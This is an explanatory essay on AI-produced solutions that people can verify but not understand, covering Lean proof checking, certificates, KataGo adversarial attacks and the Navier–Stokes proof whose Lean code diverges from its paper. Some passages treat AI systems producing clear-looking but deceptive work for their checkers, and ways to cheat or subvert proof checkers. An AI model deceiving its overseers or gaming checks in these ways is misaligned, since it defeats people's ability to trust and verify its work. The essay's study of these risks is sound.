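# Superhuman AI solutions that people cannot understand or improve on

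## Having a solution and being able to produce one

People can be given a solution to one problem without learning how to solve others. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Hindustan Times reported that he admitted he did not yet fully understand the proof.

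People can have a solution without being able to produce one themselves. If an AI system proved the Riemann Hypothesis, mathematicians would have the proof but might not have learned how to find others like it. The same can happen when an AI system produces an algorithm, a drug or a move in a board game. A *superhuman solution* is a correct or working answer that no person or team could have produced with comparable effort at the time. The definition specifies the effort and the time because nobody could rule out that people would have found the answer unaided later, perhaps after another century or two in the case of the Riemann Hypothesis.

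A *superhuman solver* is a system that reliably beats people across a whole class of problems. Its individual solutions need not be superhuman. A chess engine far stronger than any grandmaster plays many moves that a club player would also have chosen. An unreliable system can also produce a superhuman solution. For example, an AI model may go through thousands of flawed arguments before it finds one extraordinary proof. People can examine a solution directly, but they often trust a solver because of its record. In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter says that chess players trust their engines because the engines are unquestionably better than people, even where the moves make no sense to anyone. That is a good reason in chess, where the rules never change, but a weaker one when the solver is given a new kind of problem.

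### Four abilities

Someone who has a solution may lack any of four other abilities. *Verification* is establishing that the solution is correct or works, whether or not anyone sees why. *Understanding* is knowing why it works, which people show by explaining the solution, predicting where it will fail and applying its idea elsewhere. *Extension* is adapting the solution to a changed problem, generalising it or improving it. *Productive ability* is being able to produce new solutions of the same kind without the AI.

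For a long time, having a solution and being able to produce one mostly went together, at least in mathematics. Only a person who followed the reasoning of a proof could check it, so convincing others that a result was true and explaining why it was true were, as Hindustan Times puts it, the same act. A person who had found one proof could also usually find another. A schoolteacher who gives marks for the working relies on the same connection, because the working is evidence that the pupil could do the next sum.

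Outside mathematics, verifying a solution and understanding it have always been less closely linked. In medicine, clinical trials often show that a drug helps patients without showing why. The package insert of modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, lists its mechanism as unknown. Carter's example is metformin, which diabetics have taken for some 70 years, though researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

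Understanding a solution does not guarantee being able to extend it. A baker may know exactly why bread rises (yeast gives off gas, and the gluten in wheat dough traps it) and correctly predict that rice flour, which has no gluten, will give a flat loaf, but still not know what to add to the rice flour. Understanding a solution also does not mean being able to produce one. Someone who looks up the answer to a cryptic crossword clue may see at once why it fits and then be just as stuck on the next clue. A person who follows a recipe to the letter has even less than understanding, since they can verify the dinner by eating it but cannot make another from whatever is in the cupboard.

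The ability to produce solutions can also exist without much understanding. Native speakers routinely produce new grammatical sentences but mostly cannot state the rules they are following.

Even experts can have some of these abilities without the others. Peter Scholze, one of the leading mathematicians of his generation, had produced a difficult proof but still had "small lingering doubts" about it. According to Lean (2026), a slide presentation on the proof-checking software of that name, a team under Johan Commelin then verified the proof with only minor corrections, and simplified it, without fully understanding it. Scholze could produce the proof, and presumably understood it, but had not completely verified it. Commelin's team could verify it and even extend it somewhat. They were trained mathematicians who must have understood much of the proof, however, and all four abilities come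 in degrees.

A solution and the ability to produce it can also belong to either a person or a community, and the difference matters. A patient who doesn't know how penicillin kills bacteria loses little, because microbiologists know and can explain it. Nobody can give the same kind of explanation for modafinil. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) base their account of science on this distinction in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They concede that few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and that few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. But when people gave up such tasks in the past, the understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. When an AI system takes over a task, there may be nobody left who understands how to do it.

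Heidari and Mohseni set two conditions for saying that a community understands something. First, its members must grasp it, though that grasp may be spread across many of them. If no member needs to grasp anything, "group understanding" is an empty phrase. Second, the community must pass the grasp on to newcomers, which takes more than an archive of results. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, seems to have the same idea in mind when he looks forward to mathematicians "collectively" coming to understand the new proof.

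A profession can keep the ability to produce solutions even if most of its members lose it, as long as a few keep practising and teaching. It can also lose the ability without anyone forgetting anything, if experienced members retire and newcomers never learn.

### An oracle and a journal of leftovers

Heidari and Mohseni open their paper by imagining an oracle that returns a correct answer to any question, such as a vaccine against a new virus, a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture, or the structure of a protein that nobody has imaged. The oracle never explains why its answers are correct, and people may be unable to work that out. Most people would use the answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the work if the oracle went away. People would also still have to choose the questions and decide what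 the answers mean for human purposes.

The oracle example stipulates that every answer is correct, which helps separate accuracy from the other three abilities. People in the oracle's world would still lack understanding and productive ability. The lack of understanding would matter as soon as someone wanted to know why a vaccine works, and the lack of productive ability once the oracle stopped answering. The stipulation is also the least realistic part of the story, because nobody could observe that an oracle is always right. People would have to come to believe it by checking answers, and Heidari and Mohseni grant that a system more accurate than human researchers may not stay accurate in new domains.

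The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a different arrangement in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that last received a report of original research 25 years earlier. The superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth. They share findings through a direct digital brain link that ordinary humans cannot use. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers.

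Some human scientists have left the field. The rest now interpret metahuman work, which the editorial calls hermeneutics. They decipher translated papers, and experiments have recently confirmed one reading of some ten-year-old publications on genetics. They take metahuman devices apart to learn what physical principles they use, not to make competing products. They also observe metahuman laboratories from a distance, using instruments that include a portable neutrino detector, a metahuman device whose workings they do not understand.

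In terms of the four abilities, Chiang's humans can verify some things and understand a little, about a decade late, but they have stopped producing. The editorial is hopeful about extension. Metahumans tend to be unaware of human concerns, so human readers may notice applications that metahumans missed, such as a therapy that would let adults upgrade their own minds step by step. Critics in the story compare the whole effort to research on smelting bronze when steel tools are already for sale. The editorial answers that humans lose nothing by being behind because they are not competing with metahumans, and adds that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than the editorial's readers.

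Chiang's story is fiction and proves nothing about what will happen, but it distinguishes two situations that the oracle example does not. The oracle gives no explanation, while Chiang's metahumans publish their explanations in a form that human minds cannot understand. If a real AI system's solution baffles people, it would help to know which situation they are in. More work on translation could help in Chiang's case, but in the oracle's there might be nothing to translate.

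### Answers now, explanations later

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who works on technology, uses the term *intellectual debt* for the kind of backlog that Chiang's scientists are working through. According to the short definition on the Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) page, people take on this debt when they accept a machine's consistently right answers without trying to find the theory behind them. The phrase is modeled on technical debt, the programmers' term for quick fixes that work today but make the software harder to change later. People have long used drugs before understanding how they work, and in some cases the explanation never comes. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, for example, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995.

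Zittrain does not object to using unexplained answers, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for want of an explanation. But he worries about what happens as they accumulate. Without a theory, nobody can tell in advance where an answer will fail. Students at MIT, for example, painted a 3D-printed turtle so that Google's image classifier classified it as a rifle from every angle. Automated answers can also interact badly. Two booksellers on Amazon each priced a used book on fly genetics by a formula, one at 99.83% of the other's price and the other at 127.059% of the first's. Every round of repricing raised both prices by about 27%, and the cheaper copy passed $1.7 million before anyone noticed. Each formula made sense by itself, and neither involved machine learning. Zittrain also fears that research money will shift from theory to answers. He proposes that society keep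 a record of where it has used unexplained answers, so that researchers know which to explain first.

The metaphor of intellectual debt fits some solutions better than others. Zittrain was writing about statistical predictors, which can be right a thousand times and wrong the next. A proved theorem holds for every case its statement covers, so mathematicians who don't understand why it is true lack only the explanation and whatever they could have built from it. The metaphor also tends to hide the difference between explaining a solution and being able to find another. The account of aspirin's mechanism helped researchers extend the solution by giving them some leads towards better painkillers, but explaining one drug is still a long way from being able to find the next. A society could in principle explain every solution it has and still be unable to produce new ones.

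### What Lean does

Like many other proofs by AI systems, the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came as a file in Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura and others began developing at Microsoft in the early 2010s. A mathematician writes a statement and its proof in Lean, in enough detail for software to check every logical step.

A small example, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, uses in his slides, is the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. First comes a definition: a number n is odd if there is some whole number k with n = 2k + 1. Lean then displays a goal, here the claim that n² is odd, next to the facts available, here that n = 2k + 1. The user applies moves, known as tactics, that transform the goal until nothing is left to prove. To finish this one the user has to supply a whole number that plays the part of k for n². The right choice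 is 2k² + 2k, because

n² = (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

If the user offers 2k² + k instead, the algebra fails and Lean rejects the proof, whether the user is a professor, a student or an AI model that is guessing.

The finished proof goes to the *kernel*, a small section of code that applies only the basic rules of logic. Its developers keep it small because every check depends on it. Like other software, Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that, as a safeguard, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The article also contrasts the checker, an older and completely literal kind of program, with the statistical, fuzzy AI models whose work it checks.

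No mathematician can personally verify every result their work depends on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this problem a "trust bottleneck". With Lean, people who have never met can each supply a piece of a large proof without having to trust each other's competence.

People still have to check that the statement at the top of the file is the one they meant. If someone carelessly defined "odd" as n = 2k, Lean would accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", which would be a true theorem about even numbers. A successful check also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Heidari and Mohseni compare it to the word of a reliable witness, and point out that even a mathematician who goes through a proof line by line may learn that the result holds without learning why. Lean can also only check what people can state in its language, and there is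 no equivalent for checking a vaccine.

Several questions follow. When can people check a solution they could not have found, and how much does a check establish when the proof has millions of lines that nobody will read? What does understanding add once the check has succeeded, and does every solution have an explanation a person could follow? What have chess and Go players learned from machines that beat them, and how far can people adapt and improve what a machine has found? What happens to the skills of people who stop producing solutions, or of beginners who never start, and can a whole profession lose an ability this way? Could developers train AI systems to give solutions people can follow? Should people rely on solutions that nobody can follow?

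## When a solution can be checked by people who could not find it

Checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished puzzle, even one that took an expert all evening to solve. People who receive a superhuman solution depend on this difference to check it. But some solutions are as hard to check as to find, or harder, and researchers disagree about how common those are.

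### Three years of Sundays

In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk in New York on factoring large numbers. Corry (2015), in *From number theory to e-commerce*, describes how Cole went to the board and, without saying a word, worked out 2⁶⁷ by repeated multiplication and subtracted 1. Then he moved over and multiplied two other numbers:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927.

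Both calculations gave the same result, so 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, although the French friar Marin Mersenne had listed it as prime in 1644. According to the Mathematical Association of America, a colleague asked Cole in 1911 how long it had taken him to find the factors, and he answered "Three years of Sundays." The story may be embellished, and the blogger shreevatsa, in a draft history of the calculation called *How Cole factored 2^67*, is undecided about whether to believe the part about the Sundays. But anyone can check Cole's arithmetic with a pencil in a few minutes, without having to trust him.

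Finding the factors was much harder. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, explains that he first looked for a small one. Any prime factor had to leave a remainder of 1 or 1207 when divided by 1608, and with more restrictions of this kind he sifted the first sixteen million whole numbers and found nothing. (The smaller factor is about twelve times larger than that.) He then looked for two squares, x² and y², that differ by exactly 2⁶⁷ − 1. Any such pair gives factors, because

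x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y).

Further remainders narrowed the promising values of x to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384. At k = 287 he found x = 381,015,982,504, with y = 380,822,274,783. The two factors are x − y and x + y.

None of this appears in the multiplication on the board. Someone who checked it could be certain of the answer and still have no idea how to start factoring 2⁷¹ − 1. Cole's paper explains more but still leaves gaps. shreevatsa worked through it, along with the 1886 article by the schoolteacher Paul Seelhoff on which Cole mostly built, and still considers it an open question how Cole found so many of the numbers he used for sifting.

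### Certificates

Cole's factors are a *certificate*, extra information that lets a checker confirm an answer much faster than they could find it. An earlier result about the same number had no certificate. The French mathematician Édouard Lucas had a method that could show that a number was not prime without giving its factors. According to Cole, Lucas announced that by his calculations neither 2⁶⁷ − 1 nor 2⁸⁹ − 1 was prime. Readers had no factors to multiply, so they could check him only by doing a long calculation of their own. Lucas was right about the first number, but in 1911 the amateur mathematician Ralph Powers showed that the second is prime.

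Computer scientists use certificates to define *NP*, a class of yes-or-no questions such as "Does this number have a factor smaller than a billion?" A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists think that some questions in NP are outside P, and that finding an answer to these is harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

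Much of the internet's encryption relies on factoring being hard, though nobody has proved that it is. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook argues that the unreliability of AI models matters much less when people can easily reject wrong answers. A checker can also make solutions easier to find. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) studies language models that have to write text satisfying some constraint. It proves that in some simple settings, an intractable task becomes feasible when the model can consult a checker that judges whether an unfinished text can still be completed correctly.

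Many questions have no known short certificate. Suppose a chess engine reports that a move wins by force for White. This means White has a good answer to every reply by Black, and to every reply after that, so a complete justification may have to cover an enormous tree of possible games. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who can force a win is *EXPTIME-complete* for chess on boards of any size, if the rules don't limit the length of a game. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983, under the Japanese rule on repeated positions. The two problems are therefore among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time, and no polynomial-time method for them can exist. If they had short certificates, every problem in EXPTIME would have them too, which hardly any computer scientist expects. These theorems concern growing boards, so they don't strictly apply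 to the ordinary board, but a person who doubts an engine's verdict on an ordinary middle-game position usually has no short way to check it either.

### Proof, test, experience and judgement

Outside mathematics and games, checking is often hard because nobody can state exactly what a correct answer would be. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the example of choosing a fridge in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wants the fridge that is best by his own long-term values, but he can't write down a test that only that fridge would pass. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values. A commenter objected that this has little to do with NP, since choosing a fridge isn't a well-defined computational problem. That seems right, but it doesn't help Wentworth choose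 a fridge.

People can check some solutions by proof or calculation, as with Cole's factors. But mathematicians who check a proof by reading it are using their judgement, and they sometimes get it wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, stood for eleven years before anyone found the mistake. (Proof-checking software such as Lean removes most of that risk.)

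Other solutions need a test that people can repeat. A chemist can run a reaction with a new catalyst as often as she likes, and so can another laboratory. Doctors can also repeat a clinical trial. But unlike a proof, a test only covers conditions similar to those the testers tried.

For some solutions the only real test is long experience. The effects of a pension reform appear over decades. By then it is too late to try something else on the same people, and so much else has changed that economists may still disagree about what the reform did. Wentworth describes a smaller version of this problem, in which a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and the launch fails. The worker who built the backup connector may never learn whether he did his job properly, because finding out which part failed would be another large and expensive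 project.

That leaves solutions that people can check only by judgement. No experiment can settle whether an argument in moral philosophy is sound, and the philosophers who judge it disagree with each other.

The same piece of work may need several kinds of check. If a contractor writes part of an app, the client can quickly test whether it opens a file. Establishing that it has no security holes is much harder, because that is a claim about every input an attacker might try. Software engineers have methods for proving such claims, but someone first has to state the claim exactly, which Wentworth thinks is in practice at least as much work as writing the code. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato show that discovering true statements about what a program does is harder, in a precise sense, than checking statements that someone else has supplied.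 They also prove that both tasks have limits of the kind that Rice's theorem describes, so no method of checking works for every program.

### Can people check work on alignment?

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many alignment researchers hope AI systems will do much of the research, which helps only if people can tell good research from bad.

Paul Christiano thinks people can mostly check solutions they could not have found. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He offers this more as practical experience than as an argument, but examples are easy to find. People who could never design a graphics chip can find out whether one works. Any competent physicist can confirm that general relativity fits the observations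 better than Newton's theory, even if they could not have come up with it themselves.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth disputed the slogan that checking a solution is easier than finding one. He argued that people get the idea from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. So the slogan only means that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, a much weaker claim. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, but no method can tell for every program whether it will halt.

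Commenters replied that a customer who wants a program that halts can insist on one that obviously does. One of them suggested a better example. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if whoever multiplied the primes also provides them. So the same claim can be easy or nearly impossible to check, depending on whether its maker supplies a certificate, which in this case is the pair of primes.

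Christiano's view implies that people can usually judge work they couldn't do. Wentworth thinks the things in his own house are evidence against this. He expects that if he researched a random one in depth, such as his keyboard or his flip-flops, he would find flaws he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects AI systems' alignment research to have unnoticed flaws too, because the people who commission it won't know what to look for. He thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about how easy checking is, but that outsourcing most alignment work to AI has a significant chance of succeeding anyway.

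One commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, and mostly found clever features he hadn't appreciated. Buyers also don't need the best possible keyboard. Wentworth's examples seem to show that people overlook possible improvements, not that they can't tell whether a product works at all. But that is little comfort if an overlooked flaw in alignment research makes the next AI system dangerous.

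A cautious client can also send back anything that is too obscure to follow. This helps with work that looks confusing, but not with work that looks clear and contains a mistake, which is what a system trying to deceive its checkers would aim to produce. People who argue that checking is easy answer that someone else can point out the mistake. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but much easier to confirm a hole once somebody has shown where it is, especially if they use it to break in. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, says the same about ordinary bugs in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and proposes using AI models to point them out. Some evidence that flaws are easier to recognise once explained comes from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. A commenter on Wentworth's post who had looked at some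 of the results thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

People can confirm every flaw on a list without learning whether the list is complete. Demonstrating a security hole proves that a program was unsafe, but once programmers have repaired it, there is usually no short proof that no others remain. A sceptic in the same discussion added that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise even when shown them, people would mostly not know about those flaws, so the lack of examples proves little. The best reply was that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, and see how quickly the difficulty grows. They could do this in computer security, where a successful break-in shows that a flaw is real.

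The two sides also disagree about how many mistakes a checker can safely miss. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because science survives when reviewers miss errors. If a missed error meant death, the sceptic argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers either, and that delegation only needs a reasonable chance of catching bad work. That reply is right for most work. A company that catches a dishonest supplier one time in three, and then stops buying from him, has a useful check, but the same check is no use for a plan that will kill people the first time it goes wrong.

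Plans like that worry Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and to whom Christiano was replying. Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that an AI system's plan will be worth having because the system knows things about the world that people don't. If people could work out everything the plan would do, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He compares them to people in the thirteenth century looking at a correct design for an air conditioner, who wouldn't see why cold air comes out because they don't know the physical laws it depends on. He concludes that people could not first check and then safely carry out any plan powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI.

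The air conditioner example supports Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to. A thirteenth-century craftsman couldn't have verified the design by reading it, but if he had built the machine, he could have felt the cold air and known that it worked. The argument applies only to plans that nobody can try out first. Yudkowsky has such plans in mind, since he believes that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system would kill everyone.

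Christiano denies that people need any single plan of that size. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or convincingly demonstrating the risk. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn from experiments before then. He concedes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so practical failures may not force them to solve it until too late. On some of the largest questions, people will therefore have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. Wentworth's doubts are strongest on these questions, because people can check the answers only by judgement.

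In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, lists the difficulty of telling real solutions from false ones as one of the three obstacles. Yudkowsky goes further and claims that the field of AI safety couldn't recognise real progress if it happened. Experts disagree about which approaches to alignment have any chance of working, so an official who had to approve one couldn't simply defer to them. Christiano's best reply is that society has put very little effort into the problem, so the failures to date are weak evidence of how hard it is. By the same reasoning, they are also weak evidence about what a larger and older field could learn to recognise.

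### A winning record

When people can't check a solver's individual answers, they can look at its record instead, as chess players do with their engines. By 2022 the best Go programs' records looked nearly perfect. KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, was far stronger than any human professional.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program purely to beat the Go program KataGo. They used a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses, and let the attacking program consult that copy to predict its replies. The attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo had enough search time to play at a superhuman level.

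In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacker won with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then gradually surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same trick worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. People could learn it too. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, had won 14 of 15 games against a top program without computer help during play.

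KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair and two others. Newly trained attackers beat the repaired KataGo in 91% of games. When they alternated between training attackers and training KataGo to resist them, the last attacker still won 81% of games. They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games. Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the ring.

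Those experiments are now two and three years old. Go programs still outplay every professional in ordinary games, and KataGo's newer networks have been trained against the original trick. Despite these defeats, a player who wants a good move in a normal position can still rely on KataGo. But its record came mostly from games against people and programs that were trying to play good Go, so it was strong evidence of how KataGo would do against opponents like those, and very little evidence of how it would do against one trained solely to find a bad habit.

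## Machine-checked proofs too long for anyone to read

A mathematician who has a Lean proof doesn't need to rely on the track record of whatever produced it. Lean will accept a valid proof from an AI model even if the model's previous ten thousand attempts failed. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies and their staff announced proofs of famous statements that nobody had proved before, the longest about 17 million lines of code. Other people have confirmed that the code proves what it should, in one case within a day, but they have understood little of the arguments so far.

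### What a Lean check establishes

Every Lean proof starts from a formal statement of the theorem. The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was written before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe formalising it for Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean users build on. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that every other number where it is zero has a real part of ½.

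In Lean this takes only a few lines, but they use Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which depends on definitions of limits, infinite sums and complex numbers. A mistake in any of these definitions could change what the theorem means. One reason to trust them is that Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem, a well-known result about prime numbers, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been badly wrong.

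The proof code comes below the statement and consists largely of tactics like those in the odd-number example. Lean expands the tactics into a fully explicit proof, and the kernel checks every step of it. So nobody has to trust the tactics, or the AI model that chose them. A bad tactic may slow Lean down or make it fail, but a kernel that works properly will reject any invalid step.

There are two easy ways to cheat in Lean. Users can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which lets them get on with the rest and come back later. They can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone could "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis in one line by declaring it as an axiom. Reviewers therefore use Lean to list every axiom that the final theorem depends on. Any step left as "sorry" also appears on that list, and a sound proof should need only Lean's three standard axioms.

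A Lean file can also run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file might interfere with the software checking it. To prevent this, reviewers export the finished proof to a file that cannot run programs, then check that file with several kernels written by different people.

If a proof passes all this, the formal statement almost certainly follows from Lean's axioms. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they think it means, which can be surprisingly hard. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give essentially the following example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A textbook defines N as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, counting zero as natural. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. The book then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Since N doesn't exist, neither does r. But Lean's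 function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so in a careless translation N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

Real projects go wrong in similar ways. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been translated. Bastounis and colleagues report that a Lean user who went through that book could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

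### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray showed that if a flow starts out smooth, the equations have a smooth solution for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether the solution could later "blow up", giving part of the fluid an infinite speed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each one.

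On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the fluid equations can blow up. According to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, the company said around 10,000 of its AI agents had worked together on the proof for 88 hours. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean.

Mathematicians mostly believed the result but learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper is not written for humans." He thought the proof could help the field after some serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medalist, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. These reactions came after two weeks, a short time to study 166 dense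 pages.

Many experts also thought OpenAI had solved the less interesting version of the problem. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the official problem statement, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, has an option C that allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a force designed with great precision to cause the blow-up, and unlike anything in nature. Most specialists wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up with nothing pushing it. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without the force, so the method can't be extended to the case they cared about. (In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster claimed a proof of that case by other means.)

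Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. OpenAI had proved one of the official options, but the official problem was broader than the one most specialists had in mind. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this mismatch.

### A Lean version of a different argument

OpenAI's paper and its Lean code contain different proofs. To explain how this can happen, Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks, both called *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by an AI system. In the easier task, a person supplies a correct formal statement and a written proof, and the AI system succeeds if Lean accepts any proof of that statement. The harder task is to translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition, lemma and argument. Only a faithful translation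 can show that the written argument is correct.

They illustrate the difference with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for it in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean had confirmed a true claim, but the user's proof was still wrong.

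An AI system doing the easier task writes Lean code using the written proof as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the Lean proof with the written one. If the written proof contains a real error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

In OpenAI's case, the team documented two mismatches. One is in Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which bounds the solution of an equation in terms of the equation's input, a function F. In the paper, a bound on the first m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to bound the first m derivatives of the solution. The Lean version needs a bound on the first m + 5, so it proves a weaker result.

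The Lean proof needs one more derivative than the paper because it sums a series differently. The paper splits F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid, and uses the four extra derivatives to show that each wave contributes at most a constant times 1/(1 + |k|)³. The total is finite because the number of grid points at a distance of about r from the centre grows in proportion to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³ = 1/r². The Lean proof uses a fourth power instead of a third, which makes the terms shrink faster than necessary and requires the additional derivative.

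The other mismatch is in the argument that two supposed solutions of the same problem must be identical. At one point the paper bounds an integral involving the difference between the two solutions, over a region whose size depends on a number R. Its bound, slightly rearranged, is

C × [(B + 1)√B / R + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)],

and the bound in the Lean code is

C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4) / R^(7/4)].

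C is a constant that doesn't depend on R and may differ between the two bounds, B measures how large the difference between the solutions is, and A measures how sharply that difference varies. The last terms of the bounds match, but the others don't, since the paper's bound doesn't use A. The Lean code also proves its bound differently, avoiding a theorem that the paper takes from the literature. Its bound holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

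OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. OpenAI said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That would explain the mismatch, but OpenAI had described the Lean files as formalising the paper's results, which include Lemma 8.6.

None of this casts much doubt on the theorem. The Lean code is a complete proof that doesn't depend on the paper. If Lemma 8.6 turned out to be false as printed, the Lean proof would still hold, because it never uses the stronger bound. Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code solves the problem. He and his co-authors say the paper needs the same peer review as any other proof, because the Lean check doesn't establish that it is correct, but they don't claim that it is wrong.

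People who want to know why the equations blow up will still read the paper, not the code. Hindustan Times says mathematicians know the proof is worth understanding because it came with a Lean version. The mismatch between the paper and the code weakens that reason. A reader who gets stuck on page 96 can be confident that the final theorem is true, but can't tell whether they have misunderstood the paper or found a mistake in it.

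Comparing a paper with its Lean code is slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team noticed the problem only after two weeks of detailed checking. On 6 October, the day their study appeared online, OpenAI published another 722 mathematical manuscripts, some of which it later retracted or amended. At two weeks each, one team would need almost 28 years to check them all. Most of the manuscripts are probably easier than the Navier–Stokes paper, but even a tenth of that time would be almost three years.

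### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system could translate all mathematics faithfully. Their argument starts from definitions like the one of N above. Given a polynomial p in n and several other unknowns, N can be defined as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Such an n exists for some polynomials but not for others. A faithful translator would have to find out whether it exists, because if N doesn't exist, there is nothing to translate.

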